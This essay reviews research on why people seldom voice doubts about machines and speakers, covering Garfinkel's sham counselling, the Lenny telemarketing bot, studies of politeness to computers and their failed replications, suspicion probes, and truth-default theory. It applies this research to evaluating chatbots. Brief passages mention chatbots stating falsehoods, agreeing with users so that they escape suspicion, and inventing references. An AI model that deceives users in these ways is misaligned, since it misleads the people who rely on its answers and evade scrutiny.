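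The sociologist Harold Garfinkel (1959), in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures*, designed an experiment around this tendency. He told ten undergraduates that they were trying out a new way of getting advice on personal problems. Each described a problem and asked at least ten yes-or-no questions over an intercom. The "counselor" in the next room answered "yes" or "no" from a list prepared in advance with a table of random numbers. After each answer, the student unplugged the intercom and recorded comments that the counselor could not hear.

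All ten students got through the questions easily and took the answers as advice. One asked whether he should keep seeing a girl of another religion if his father approved only reluctantly. The "yes" surprised him, and he thought the counsellor was "not quite aware of my dad and his reactions". Another heard first that he could get a physics degree, then that he could not, and then that he should quit school. He concluded that it would be "rather foolish for me to pursue my work any further". When answers contradicted each other, students decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind or did not know the whole situation.

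The unplugged intercom makes this unusually good evidence about belief, because the students could call an answer absurd without offending the counsellor. They also clearly noticed some of the oddities, so neither politeness towards him nor inattention explains why they kept treating the answers as advice. They may still have been polite to the researchers, who would hear the tape. Garfinkel also reproduces only two of the ten sessions and doesn't say how many students reacted in each way.

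Some students suspected a trick but were reluctant to act on the suspicion. It tended to fade if the answers made sense, and was least likely to last when the answers matched what the student already thought or wanted. While it lasted, students became unwilling to continue. If the same holds for chatbots, users will be less suspicious of a system that agrees with them, whether or not it is accurate, and those who do become suspicious may leave without saying why.

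When Garfinkel revealed the deception, the students were "intensely chagrined", and most began to stress the faults of the procedure. A researcher who interviewed them only then would have heard a more sceptical account than the tapes recorded.

### Lenny and the telemarketers

Lenny is a set of 16 recordings of someone imitating a chatty old man. People who receive an unwanted sales call can transfer it to a server that plays the recordings in a fixed order. The software doesn't recognise speech. It plays the next recording once the caller has been silent for about a second and a half, and after the sixteenth it goes back to the fifth.

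Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, examined why this works so well. In an early recording, the old man complains of trouble hearing, so callers repeat themselves. The next recordings are versions of "yes", which suit most sales questions. His hesitations also give callers a ready explanation for the strange replies that follow. The 200 calls that Sahin and colleagues had transcribed lasted ten minutes and 13 seconds on average, and the caller realised and said that he was talking to a recording or an automated system in only 11 of them, about 5%.

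The 11 callers are only those who said aloud what they had realised, so Lenny did not necessarily deceive the other 95%. Five more noticed the repetitions and said that something was wrong, seven thought that Lenny had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked whether he was playing a prank. If none of these groups overlap, 27 callers (13.5%) remarked on a problem, although the seven who suspected dementia still took Lenny for a person. Nobody knows how many of the other 173 had doubts but did not voice them.

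Callers who recognised the recording also had reasons to carry on. Two of them said they were still getting paid for the call, so a long call is poor evidence that the caller was fooled. Other callers pretended they could not hear Lenny or had to go to a meeting. Such an excuse is considerate if Lenny is a lonely old man, and a safe way out for a caller who suspects a machine but isn't sure.

Hanging up can also be a sign that a caller has recognised the machine. Scammers hung up without a goodbye in 89% of their calls, and those offering fake technical support did so every time. Sahin and colleagues suggest that these callers did not want to waste time on someone who ignored their instructions. Some may have realised they were talking to a machine, but we can't tell from a recording why a caller hung up.

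The 200 calls were also far from typical. They came from 487 calls the server's owner had chosen to publish, using criteria that changed over three years. Sahin and colleagues picked calls at random while keeping the same spread of lengths, then added some unusual ones, including one that lasted an hour. In the server's log of 19,402 calls, 78% lasted less than two minutes. The other 4,094 averaged 5.6 minutes, about half the sample's average. In VICE's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet’s Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, the server's maintainer said that only 1 to 2% of calls exceed ten minutes.

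Many of the short calls involved no conversation, because the transfer failed or an automatic dialler never connected a salesperson. Others may have ended when a caller recognised the recording within seconds. If one in ten of the roughly 15,300 short calls ended that way and the rest contained no conversation, more than a quarter of the callers who spoke with Lenny would have recognised a machine, even if nobody in the longer calls did.

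## Whether people are polite to machines

Telemarketers who made excuses to Lenny may have been sparing the feelings of what they took for a person, but chatbot users usually know they are talking to a machine. If people aren't polite to machines, politeness towards the chatbot can't explain why users let its errors pass or rate it well afterwards. Since the 1990s, researchers have tested whether people are polite to machines, mostly by having them rate a device and varying which device collects the rating.

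### Face and the machine

*Mind Your Ps and Qs*, a study of online discussion groups, traces the idea of face, or public standing, to the sociologist Erving Goffman. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea. They distinguished positive face, the wish to be liked, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. An act that goes against either wish is called face-threatening. Telling a tour guide that she has a date wrong threatens her positive face, and asking her to repeat the tour threatens her negative face.

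*Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) describes how Brown and Levinson work out the seriousness of a threat by adding together the social distance between the two people, the power one has over the other, and the size of the imposition. People should therefore word a remark most carefully when they ask a lot of a stranger who has power over them. A tourist might tell a close friend "No, 1889" but ask an eminent historian "Could it have been 1889?"

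*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* describes four ways to carry out a face-threatening act. A user whose chatbot gives the wrong year for the Eiffel Tower could be blunt ("Wrong, it was 1889"), friendly ("Great summary, though I think it was 1889"), deferential ("Sorry to bother you, but could you check the date?") or indirect ("Wasn't there a world's fair around then?"). Someone who finds even a hint too awkward can let the error pass.

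Two of the three factors, power and imposition, should matter little with a machine. A chatbot cannot fire the user or complain about them to other people, and asking it to redo an answer imposes on nobody. Social distance is harder to assess, because a chatbot may write like an old friend even to someone who has never used it. The theory therefore suggests that people will be fairly blunt with machines, unless they respond to a chatbot's apologies and friendly phrases as if it had a face to protect.

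Silence can also protect users' own face, even if the machine has none to lose. Someone who corrects a chatbot and turns out to be wrong may feel foolish, particularly if a researcher will read the conversation.

*Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* argues that face theory may not suit every kind of robot, because face mainly concerns verbal communication and people also interact with robots nonverbally. This objection matters less for chatbots, because people interact with them almost entirely in words.

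### The same-computer experiment

Reeves and Nass (1996) claim that people are polite to a computer that asks about itself, just as they are to a person who asks about their own work. If Reeves or Nass rang a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less kind about it if somebody else rang. This claim is part of a broader theory, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which holds that people of any age or experience automatically apply social rules to machines. Reeves and Nass argue that people do this because human brains evolved in a world where only living things behaved socially.

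The main evidence about politeness comes from experiments that Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney published in 1999. In the text-based version, Stanford undergraduates used a computer that supposedly chose facts about American culture to suit what they already knew, but everyone saw the same 20 facts in the same order. The computer then gave a 12-question test and told every student that they had got the same eight questions right. It also praised its own teaching, with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well", so that the polite answer would be obvious.

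The students then rated the sessions on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group answered on the computer they had just used, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the rest on paper. The computer had no voice or face in this version and called itself "this computer" rather than "I", which removed most of the obvious reasons to treat it as a person.

Students who answered on the same computer gave higher ratings, averaging 5.6 on the study's overall index, compared with 4.5 for those who answered on the other computer. Their answers also varied less. Nass and colleagues associated greater variation with greater honesty, so they took this as a sign of white lies. In both of their experiments, the same-computer group gave significantly higher ratings than each of the other groups.

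The effects were very large. Researchers often express a difference between groups as Cohen's *d*, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large, and the values in these experiments ranged from 1.07 to 2.06. But each group had only ten people, so a *d* of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.5. With ten people per group, a difference also has to reach about 0.94 to be statistically significant. Any significant result would therefore have looked large even if the true effect was modest.

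The result also has possible explanations other than politeness. Students in the different-computer group had to go to another room, where the computer's praise of itself was no longer fresh in their minds. Those who stayed where they were may have guessed that the researchers wanted them to agree with it. A change in responses caused by guesses about the researcher's aims is called a demand effect.

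Students who responded automatically might also have believed their own ratings. Nass and Moon (2000) describe politeness to computers as an overlearned habit and reject the idea that it is intentional. If that is right, a student could give a generous rating without holding a harsher private opinion, and would honestly deny having been polite. The experiment shows that answers depended on who asked, but it doesn't show which answer was closer to what the students believed.

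### What happened in larger studies

Later researchers tried the same idea with other devices. Hoffmann, Krämer and colleagues (2009), in *Media Equation Revisited*, had 63 people talk for ten minutes with Max, a life-sized animated character. The participants then rated Max by answering his questions, by filling in a paper questionnaire in front of him, or by filling in the questionnaire in another room. Those who answered Max rated him as more competent than those who wrote their answers in front of him. The other three scales, which covered friendliness, naturalness and how active or dominant he seemed, showed no significant difference.

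With several scales and three groups, one significant difference can easily arise by chance. The pattern is also odd because people in another room had the least reason to be polite to Max, yet their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the people Max questioned.

Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula (2010) varied both the computer and the website in an experiment with 72 people. Changing the computer made no significant difference, but changing the website did. Schütz's (2007) Swedish master's thesis, *Är vi artiga mot virtuella agenter?*, likewise concluded that people were polite to an on-screen character but not to the computer displaying it. Both studies are small, but they raise the possibility that participants in chatbot research may treat a questionnaire on the same laptop as a different questioner if it opens in another website.

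Carolus and colleagues (2018) had 108 people try a smartphone and then rate it. Ratings were almost identical whether people answered on that phone or on another unfamiliar one, but lower when they answered on their own phones. The researchers had expected the lower ratings, on the theory that people feel closer to their own phone and answer it more honestly. Holding a familiar phone might also have reminded people of what they preferred about it.

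An earlier study of handheld computers found the opposite of politeness. In *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, 25 people each performed seven tasks on a handheld computer or smartphone. They named fewer things they liked and more things they disliked when the device was present. Perhaps seeing it helped them remember its faults.

People might be expected to be more polite to robots than to computers, since robots have bodies and can gesture. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had 107 students at a German military university chat with Pepper, a humanoid robot, for about a minute and a half. A hidden operator controlled Pepper, which asked about topics such as pets and favourite colours. Then a tablet, a smaller robot or Pepper itself read out the rating questions, and the students answered aloud. The students did not rate Pepper's likability or the quality of the conversation significantly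 higher when Pepper asked. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication of the 1999 study.

The closest repetition is by Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. She followed the original scripts with 132 participants at a Dutch university but left out the group that answered on paper. The average rating was 5.7 on both the same computer and the other one, and answers varied about as much in both groups. With this many participants, the result is hard to reconcile with the original effect, though it is still compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

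The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's *d*. Positive values mean kinder ratings when the device asked about itself.

| Study | Participants | Device they rated | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nass, Moon and Carney | 10 per group | Desktop tutor | Another computer, or paper | 1.07 to 2.06 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 63 | Animated character | Paper, in the same room | 0.66 for competence; nothing significant on three other scales |
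| Karr-Wisniewski and Prietula | 72 | Computer and website | Another computer | Not significant (0.49 between websites) |
| Carolus and colleagues | 108 | Smartphone | Another unfamiliar phone | 0.015 |
| Carolus and colleagues | 108 | Smartphone | Participant's own phone | 0.57 |
| Leichtmann and Nitsch | 107 | Humanoid robot | Another robot | 0.41 for likability, 0.07 for quality; neither significant |
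| Leichtmann and Nitsch | 107 | Humanoid robot | Tablet | −0.06 for likability, −0.38 for quality; neither significant |
| Heyselaar | 132 | Desktop tutor | Another computer | −0.03 |

These results make a large, universal effect very unlikely. They don't rule out a small one, because most of the studies were too small to detect it. Leichtmann and Nitsch calculated that they would have needed 222 participants to have a good chance of finding an effect of the size typical in social psychology.

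Much larger studies have tested a related claim, discussed in Tourangeau (2001), that even the wording of a computer interface can lead people to give socially desirable answers. Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger ran two web experiments and a telephone study, each with more than 1,000 participants. They added human touches such as pictures and voices, then measured how flatteringly people presented themselves. Only one effect was significant across the three studies, and it was very small. But these participants were answering questions about themselves, and people might try to look good in front of a machine without being polite about the machine.

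People's beliefs about who is asking may matter more than such touches. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or engage an interviewer they thought was human than one they thought was a computer.

### Did computers stop being novel?

Heyselaar thinks the original effect was real but has worn off. In the early 1990s, even students who used computers every day mostly used them for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new. She suggests that people treat a technology as a social actor only while it is novel. If so, politeness to chatbots may already be fading.

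I don't find this explanation of the earlier failures convincing. Only five of Leichtmann and Nitsch's 107 students had taken part in a robot experiment before, and none of the people in the handheld-computer study had used such a device, yet neither group was kinder to the device in front of it. Novelty might also make people more enthusiastic about a machine in general. That should raise the machine's ratings wherever people give them, so it would not by itself create a gap between ratings given on two identical computers.

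Heyselaar also mentions that modern participants may assume all computers share data through the cloud and so be polite on both computers. Her two averages resemble the original same-computer average of 5.6, as this would predict. But Dutch students in 2022 may have had a higher opinion of the tutor than Stanford students did, and she did not ask participants what they assumed.

The social-actor theory remains popular. Lombard and Xu propose an updated version in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* that distinguishes stronger and weaker social cues. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of current AI systems, still calls the original "a useful theoretical anchor".

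### Evidence from chatbots

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people rate an LLM more kindly when the chatbot itself asks for the rating than when they fill in a separate form. This is surprising, because the experiment would be cheap and chatbots can easily ask for their own ratings.

Recent studies of AI interviewers come close to testing whether people are polite to machines, but they don't compare two ways of asking for ratings. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents knew the interviewer was an AI and rated it above the midpoint of the scale for being polite, motivating, clear, impartial and compassionate. Those averages alone cannot show whether the AI earned the ratings or respondents were being polite. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) used only a separate Google Form, so it has only the opposite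 half of the comparison.

There is much more evidence on how people word their messages to chatbots, and most of it points to bluntness. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone in 250,000 conversations and found it blunt in 81.5%, neutral in 11.6% and polite in 5.6%. "Blunt" meant terse commands or bare requests, and only 0.9% of conversations were rude. One would expect this if users think a request places no burden on the machine.

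People describe themselves as much more polite. EnterpriseAM's *Why we're polite to an AI that doesn't care* reports a December 2024 survey in which 70% of users said they used niceties with chatbots. Of those asked why, 82% said it just felt polite, and the other 18% worried that a future AI might hold their manners against them. Someone who occasionally types "thanks" can truthfully say yes to the survey and still be blunt in most conversations, so the 70% doesn't measure how often people are polite. Some people may also claim good manners because that is the socially desirable answer.

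Politeness also wears off during a conversation. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, gave 1,684 people a series of text-based tasks with an AI. Participants' politeness declined faster than it did in a comparison set of conversations between people, recovered briefly when a second task began, and lasted longer when the AI had a human face as its icon. After statistical adjustment, people who used AI every day were slightly more polite than others, which does not fit the idea that familiarity makes people ruder to machines. The experiment ran in 2024, so its AI was well behind current systems.

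Voice may also encourage courtesy. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which 25 university students were more polite to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing, and also attributed more consciousness to it. The sample was small and came from a single university, but the result suggests that findings from typed chats may not apply to voice assistants.

Users may word things politely without trying to save the machine's face. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) counted softeners such as hedges, apologies and "please" in 15,881 conversations with versions of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 Mini. Users had a higher rate of softeners than the chatbot, which Mitiaeva and Xiao interpret as people remaining socially careful with a partner that isn't. But the difference was tiny, and a hedge such as "I think it was 1889" may express real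 uncertainty. Mitiaeva and Xiao also chose not to compare the amount of softening with that in conversations between people, because the two sets of conversations differed in too many other ways.

If most users are blunt with chatbots, politeness is a weak explanation for why a user replies "oh, okay" to a wrong date. It seems more likely that the user doesn't care about the date or isn't sure enough to argue. But people who make blunt requests may still be polite when they criticize, and none of these studies counted how often users who had noticed an error softened or withheld the correction.

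### Other reasons for kind ratings

People may rate a machine generously because they are thinking of the people who built it, not because they are being polite to the machine. Leichtmann and Nitsch had told their students that they were testing a newly developed algorithm, so a harsh rating could have seemed like criticism of the researchers. On a five-point scale, the students' average agreement was 3.3 that they had thought of the "human behind the machine" and 2.5 that they had thought of the programmer. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, ruled out thoughts of the programmer as the explanation for Max's higher rating.

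The students rated the conversation with Pepper between 4.1 and 4.4 out of 5 on average, whichever device asked for the rating, which left little room for politeness to raise the ratings. Some people give high ratings to almost anything, and others may really have enjoyed the conversation.

Experiments that vary who asks for the rating cannot detect most of these influences. If everyone added a point to a chatbot's rating out of consideration for its designers, the chatbot and a separate form would collect the same average, a point too high. Politeness towards the researcher would go undetected in the same way. The null results are therefore evidence against politeness towards the device, but not evidence that people rate machines honestly.

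People in these experiments also had little to complain about. Leichtmann and Nitsch suggest that a more controversial conversation, or one with some small errors, might have produced more bias. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to tell a machine that it had deceived them. Someone who catches a chatbot in a falsehood has more criticism to hold back than someone who has just discussed wall colors with it, but may also feel that the chatbot no longer deserves courtesy. Schütz saw a hint of this second effect in her second experiment, where people who had received bad results from the on-screen character were less polite to it.

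## Admitting to a researcher that one saw through it

Judges in an experiment who feel no need to be polite to a chatbot may still want to help the researcher studying it. Saying "I knew it was a machine" may mean telling the researcher that the deception failed and the session's data are useless, so a cooperative participant has a reason to keep quiet.

Researchers who deceive participants often use a suspicion probe to check whether the deception worked. The probe is a set of questions, asked after the experiment, about whether anything seemed odd. Psychologists have tested how honestly people answer these questions, mostly in experiments on students that did not involve AI.

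### The pact of ignorance

Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants go to great lengths to be useful. Acquaintances who agreed to do a favour asked "Why?" when told to do five push-ups, while those who agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" Orne's team also left people alone with 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and they were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. These were informal trials with three or four people per group.

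Orne thought participants worked so hard because they wanted the study to succeed and their own part in it to count. Participants also know that researchers may drop someone who has learned too much. The researcher doesn't want to lose data either, so neither side looks hard for a problem. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". His example was a repeat of Solomon Asch's group-pressure experiments, in which the researcher's accomplices pose as participants. Afterwards the experimenter asks, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The participant says no, and nobody pursues the matter.

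Orne believed that people play the good participant largely without being aware of it, so they can keep this pact without consciously lying. But he also thought that when the researcher's hopes are too obvious, people may try too hard to be honest, which can bias their answers the other way.

### Participants who knew the secret

To find out how many people conceal what they know, a researcher needs participants who certainly know something. In *Effect of positive feedback on compliance following transgression*, McMillen and Austin (1971) used an accomplice to give students that knowledge. Eighty male psychology students waited in pairs for an experiment, and the accomplice came in, said he had left a book behind, and chatted with them. He told half of the students that most of the correct answers on the coming test were "B". The experimenter then asked each pair whether either of them had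 heard anything about the experiment, and nobody said yes. On the 50-question test, students who had heard the tip marked "B" 15.0 times on average, compared with 11.0 for the others, so at least some of them used the tip they had denied hearing.

This experimenter asked before the test, and anyone who answered honestly had to do so in front of another student who was keeping quiet. Some students seem to have felt guilty. Among those who received neither feedback on the test nor a flattering personality report, students who had heard the tip offered 63 minutes of help with marking questionnaires, compared with 1.5 minutes for the others. The difference reversed when the experimenter told students they had done well. McMillen and Austin report that no student, when questioned at the end, admitted suspecting the accomplice, though their own results are a reason to doubt such answers.

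*Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) describes seven students who were trying out a new experiment with a graduate student posing as an eighth. When the experimenter left the room, the seven ignored an instruction not to talk, compared the feedback they had received on a task and realised it was false. The experimenter later announced that the experiment had involved deception and asked on three occasions whether they had been suspicious. None of the seven said they had been, and six also answered written questions as if they believed the feedback.

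Taylor and Shepperd suggest that the students didn't want to confess to breaking a rule, wanted to protect the experiment, or feared looking foolish if they were wrong. Seven people is a very small sample, and these seven had an unusual reason to stay silent because they had broken a rule together.

In Nichols and Maner's *The good-subject effect* (2008), an accomplice told 100 participants the study's supposed hypothesis. They tended to behave in ways that confirmed it, depending partly on how they felt about the experiment or the experimenter. According to a later review by Blackhart and colleagues (2012), none of them admitted when questioned afterwards that they had been told.

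The same review lists two more experiments with leaked information, in which 1 of 16 and 1 of 81 participants admitted having received it. Concealment was less common in a 1973 study by Newberry, where between 30% and 80% of participants lied about the leak, depending on the conditions. They lied less on a questionnaire than to an experimenter.

### Rewards and computer questionnaires

Blackhart and colleagues also tested whether researchers could get more honest answers. In their main experiment, 624 students took a test of "social perception" and received made-up scores. A stranger in the hallway had warned half of them, "None of it is true, though; they are just trying to trick you." Afterwards, students answered questions about the study either in an interview with an experimenter or alone at a computer. Half could earn a $5 gift certificate by correctly stating the study's purpose. Raters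 who didn't know which students had heard the warning scored their answers from 1 (no awareness of the deception) to 5 (complete awareness).

The average score was only 1.78. The reward and the computer each raised it by slightly more than a quarter of a point. On a separate five-point scale for admitting having heard about the study beforehand, students who had heard the warning averaged 1.21 and the rest 1.10, so a researcher could hardly have told the two groups apart from those answers.

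In the next experiment, 139 students answered alone at a computer for at least five minutes, after a stronger appeal to the scientific importance of honesty. Some could earn an extra course credit. Average awareness rose to 2.99, and to 3.30 among students who could earn the credit. But only 36 of the 69 students who knew about the deception scored 4 or 5, so nearly half didn't clearly reveal it. The offer of credit also made students slightly less likely to admit that somebody had tipped them off, perhaps because they feared losing it.

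The improved questions may not be the only reason for the higher scores, because Blackhart and colleagues also changed the deception. These students heard that their personality meant they would end up alone, which may be easier to doubt than a test score.

To find out why people keep quiet, the researchers asked another 456 students to imagine discovering something during a study. The students chose which worries would affect whether they told the experimenter, then which would affect an average participant's decision.

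| Worry | For themselves | For an average participant |
|---|---|---|
| Ruining the study | 44% | 35% |
| Losing credit or payment | 39% | 59% |
| Getting someone else into trouble | 35% | 38% |
| Getting into trouble themselves | 31% | 42% |
| Looking like a fool | 26% | 33% |

The answers concern imagined situations, and each worry could be a reason to tell or not to tell. Someone afraid of ruining a study might confess because of that fear. The larger figure for payment in the second column may be closer to the truth, if people would rather attribute that motive to others than to themselves. Some students also said they wouldn't care enough to mention it, or would assume that whatever happened was part of the experiment.

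Researchers' habits make the problem worse. Of 77 psychologists who answered a survey by Blackhart and colleagues, 57% said the experimenter questions participants in person, which was the less productive method in the main experiment. None used a separate interviewer, although Orne had recommended one who doesn't know how the participant behaved. And 58% discard the data of participants who admit to full awareness, so the person asking often stands to lose data if the participant answers honestly.

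### Claiming a suspicion one never had

A probe can also produce too many reports of suspicion. Someone who has just learned of a trick may say "I thought so" out of embarrassment or hindsight bias. In the Association for Psychological Science article *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, psychologist David Chester warns that the question itself may lead people to look back on the whole study with suspicion.

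People also suspect tricks in honest studies. Krasnow, Howard and Eisenbruch (2019) gave more than 600 people a set of economic games without deceiving them, and some still reported suspicion. According to the Psychonomic Society's *To deceive or not to deceive*, those people played much like everyone else. They may have honestly reported a mistaken suspicion they had during the games, or they may have first thought of deception when they read the question.

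Students in Blackhart and colleagues' main experiment may have over-reported their awareness of the deception. When the researchers explained the deception and asked again, the average awareness score rose from 1.78 to 2.32. It rose by a similar amount whether or not students had heard the warning. If the explanation had only freed people to confess, the students who had known all along should have changed more. But students who hadn't heard the warning almost never claimed that somebody had tipped them off, averaging 1.07 on that scale, perhaps because it is easier to exaggerate a vague suspicion than to invent a conversation.

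*No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion*, a preprint, reports a more direct test. Before the probe, the researchers admitted to some participants that they had deceived them. These participants reported no more suspicion than others. In a second experiment, the suspicions participants reported did not reflect what the researchers had admitted. This is good evidence against one route to over-reporting, in which people work out that they were deceived and then claim to have known. It is weaker evidence that probes are harmless, because both groups answered a probe. If being asked is enough to make everyone think of a trick, a confession from the researcher would add little.

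The wording of the question also matters. *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* describes a mock trial in which 275 people discussed a case in a chatroom with simulated jurors. When asked whether anything had seemed strange, 14.5% said the chatroom was simulated and the other jurors weren't real. Another 24% thought the jurors were actors or had read a different version of the case, and 28.4% thought they had remembered the case wrongly. A yes-or-no question about suspicion could have produced any figure from 14.5% to 67%, depending on what people took it to mean.

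### Proposals for better probes

Nobody has systematically checked whether suspicion probes measure suspicion, and many papers don't mention using one. Barrett, Neuberg and Luce (2023), in *Suspicion About Suspicion Probes*, examined 1,130 studies in a leading social psychology journal and found that 13% of those that used deception reported a probe. Yet when Blackhart and colleagues surveyed 77 psychologists, only two said they don't use one. Researchers may exaggerate how often they ask, or they may ask and leave the answers out of their papers.

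Barrett and colleagues want journals to require researchers to describe the probe, how they scored it, and why they kept or excluded particular people. They also call for experiments that test whether probes work and scales that measure how suspicious people are in general. Leaked-secret experiments are well suited to testing probes, because the researcher knows which participants should say yes.

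Chester would go further and use probes only in pilot studies, not to exclude participants, until someone has validated them. He points out that groups whom scientists have exploited have good reason to be suspicious, so excluding suspicious people may disproportionately remove members of those groups. His argument against exclusion is persuasive, but it helps less in AI research, where suspicion is often the outcome researchers want to measure.

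### When the secret is an AI

Applying these experiments to AI is an inference, since none of the leaked-secret studies had an AI partner. *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026) describes a recent study in which people learned after a video call that the other participant was an AI. The researchers then asked how long they had taken to realise it, "if at all". One person who chose less than ten seconds explained, "It was super laggy." That person may have identified a machine at once, or may have blamed the internet connection until the researchers said the other participant was an AI.

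Suppose 40 of 100 people in such a study say they suspected an AI. That count could arise if 80 suspected it and half of them kept quiet, or if 25 suspected it and said so while 15 others claimed a suspicion they never had.

Whether participants are more likely to under-report or over-report noticing the AI probably depends on when the researchers ask. Before the reveal, a participant who mentions AI risks spoiling the study, so under-reporting should be the main danger. After it, there is little left to spoil, and claiming to have noticed makes the participant look perceptive. But this change may not happen for everyone, since Taylor and Shepperd's students stayed silent even after the experimenter announced the deception.

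Under-reporting is also likely to be milder in AI studies than in the experiments where nobody confessed, because someone who only finds a partner odd has no informant to protect and has broken no rule. In Blackhart and colleagues' second experiment on probes, students revealed that they were aware of the deception more readily than they admitted that someone had tipped them off, with averages of 2.99 and 1.44.

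Wellyanto and colleagues ran a version of their impersonation game that concealed the AI. At the end of an interview, they asked participants whether they had suspected an AI, and only then told them the truth. This order is safer because the reveal can't influence the answers, but participants may find it harder to tell researchers in an interview that the deception failed.

Asking early doesn't remove mistaken suspicions, because people sometimes suspect human partners too. *Are you an AI?* (2026) reports that clients of a crisis counselling service suspected AI use in 0.8% of conversations in June 2024 and 2.6% in March 2025. Researchers could estimate how common mistaken suspicions are by asking people with human partners the same question before any reveal. They would still miss suspicions that people in either group kept to themselves.

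*Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes a study in which researchers secretly alter people's answers and ask them to explain the altered versions. After the researchers reveal the changes, participants report whether they noticed them, whether they said anything at the time and, if not, why. The possible reasons include "I avoided/hesitated saying so", "I thought it was part of the experiment" and "I did not care". Because participants already know about the changes when they answer, some may claim to have noticed ones they missed.

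## Reluctance to say that a speaker is lying

Telling a researcher that something seemed odd risks spoiling the study. Saying that a partner lied also means accusing someone, and a false accusation can hurt both the accuser and the accused. Listeners make few accusations even when lies are common, either because they believe what they hear or because they doubt it and don't say so. The number of accusations against a chatbot is a fair guide to belief if most users who never call it a liar believe it, but it makes the chatbot look more convincing than it was if many of them have silent doubts. Most experiments on this question used human speakers, so applying their results to AI is extrapolation.

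### Believing by default

The communication researcher Timothy Levine argues in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)* that people believe others unless something, such as a contradiction, triggers suspicion. Without a trigger, they don't even consider that the speaker might be lying. Levine considers this sensible because most people are honest most of the time, and communication could hardly work if listeners checked every remark.

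Listeners tend to believe what speakers tell them, which is known as truth bias. Levine first saw it in an experiment he published with Steve McCornack in 1990, in which participants were still inclined to believe the speaker after the researchers had made them highly suspicious. Listeners are also poor at telling lies from truths. Levine's IAI article *When to believe lies* puts their average accuracy at about 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

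The other explanation is that people suspect more than they say. Calling someone a liar seriously threatens their face, and people soften or delay even ordinary disagreement. On this view, someone who hears a doubtful story may think "that can't be right" but say "oh, really?"

Researchers could test the two explanations by interrupting a conversation and asking listeners in private what they are thinking, without mentioning honesty. Few will bring up honesty if Levine is right, but many will report doubts if people are suspicious and keep quiet about it. *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019) supports Levine's explanation, since it found that people seldom assess honesty unless prompted.

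Another test would be to ask all participants whether the speaker lied, but let only half answer anonymously. The question itself may arouse suspicion, but it would do so in both groups, so any extra accusations in the anonymous group would be ones that people in the other group had held back. If both groups accused the speaker equally often, fear of being identified could not explain the low rate of accusations.

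Both explanations can apply to the same conversation. A user may believe a chatbot's first ten answers by default, notice that the eleventh contradicts the third, and then say nothing about it.

The default may also be weaker online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis in which more than 190,000 participants judging online content rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. It is unclear whether users treat a chatbot more like a web page or a person talking to them. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies his theory to AI and opens with students who used references that an AI had made up. Students risk being caught if they hand in fake references, so these students probably had no strong suspicion, though some may not have cared enough to check.

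### Suspicion behind harmless questions

Buller, Strzyzewski and Comstock (1991), in *Interpersonal deception*, showed that people can hide suspicion in what they say. They had interviewers question a friend or a stranger, who either lied or told the truth. They made half of the interviewers suspicious, and half of the interviewers asked probing questions. The suspicious interviewers asked questions that seemed less suspicious than the others' questions, apparently because they were trying to hide their doubts.

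The interviewers didn't entirely hide their suspicion. Their nonverbal behaviour suggested that they were thinking harder, and the interviewees sensed the suspicion, particularly when it came from a friend. Liars who sensed it adopted a more pleasant manner. Neither suspicion, probing nor friendship made the interviewers better at detecting lies. Burgoon, Buller and colleagues, in *Interpersonal Deception*, likewise found that people perceived suspicion when it was present.

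A researcher who had only a transcript of these interviews might have picked out the wrong people as suspicious. The same could easily happen with a typed chat, which has no facial expressions or tone of voice. But the researchers had planted the suspicion, so the experiment doesn't show how often people become suspicious on their own. Real lies had the opposite effect from planted suspicion, leading interviewers to ask more suspicious-looking questions. Perhaps people hide a doubt more carefully when someone else has given it to them than when it comes from what they have just heard.

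### Participants compared with observers

If politeness makes people hold back accusations, those who only watch a conversation should accuse more often than those who take part. In one experiment, 50 observers each watched videotapes of two interviews in which the interviewee either lied or told the truth. The interviewers thought the interviewees were more truthful than the observers did and were less accurate at detecting deception. Dunbar, Ramirez and Burgoon (2003), in *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit*, also found that participants were more lenient and less accurate than observers.

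The usual explanation for participants' lower accuracy is that they miss things because they are busy keeping the conversation going. That may be true, but reluctance to accuse could produce the same result on its own. If observers accuse 60 of 100 liars and 40 of 100 honest speakers, 60% of their verdicts are correct. If participants have the same suspicions but keep half of them to themselves, they accuse 30 liars and 20 honest speakers, and their accuracy is 55%, even though they noticed just as much.

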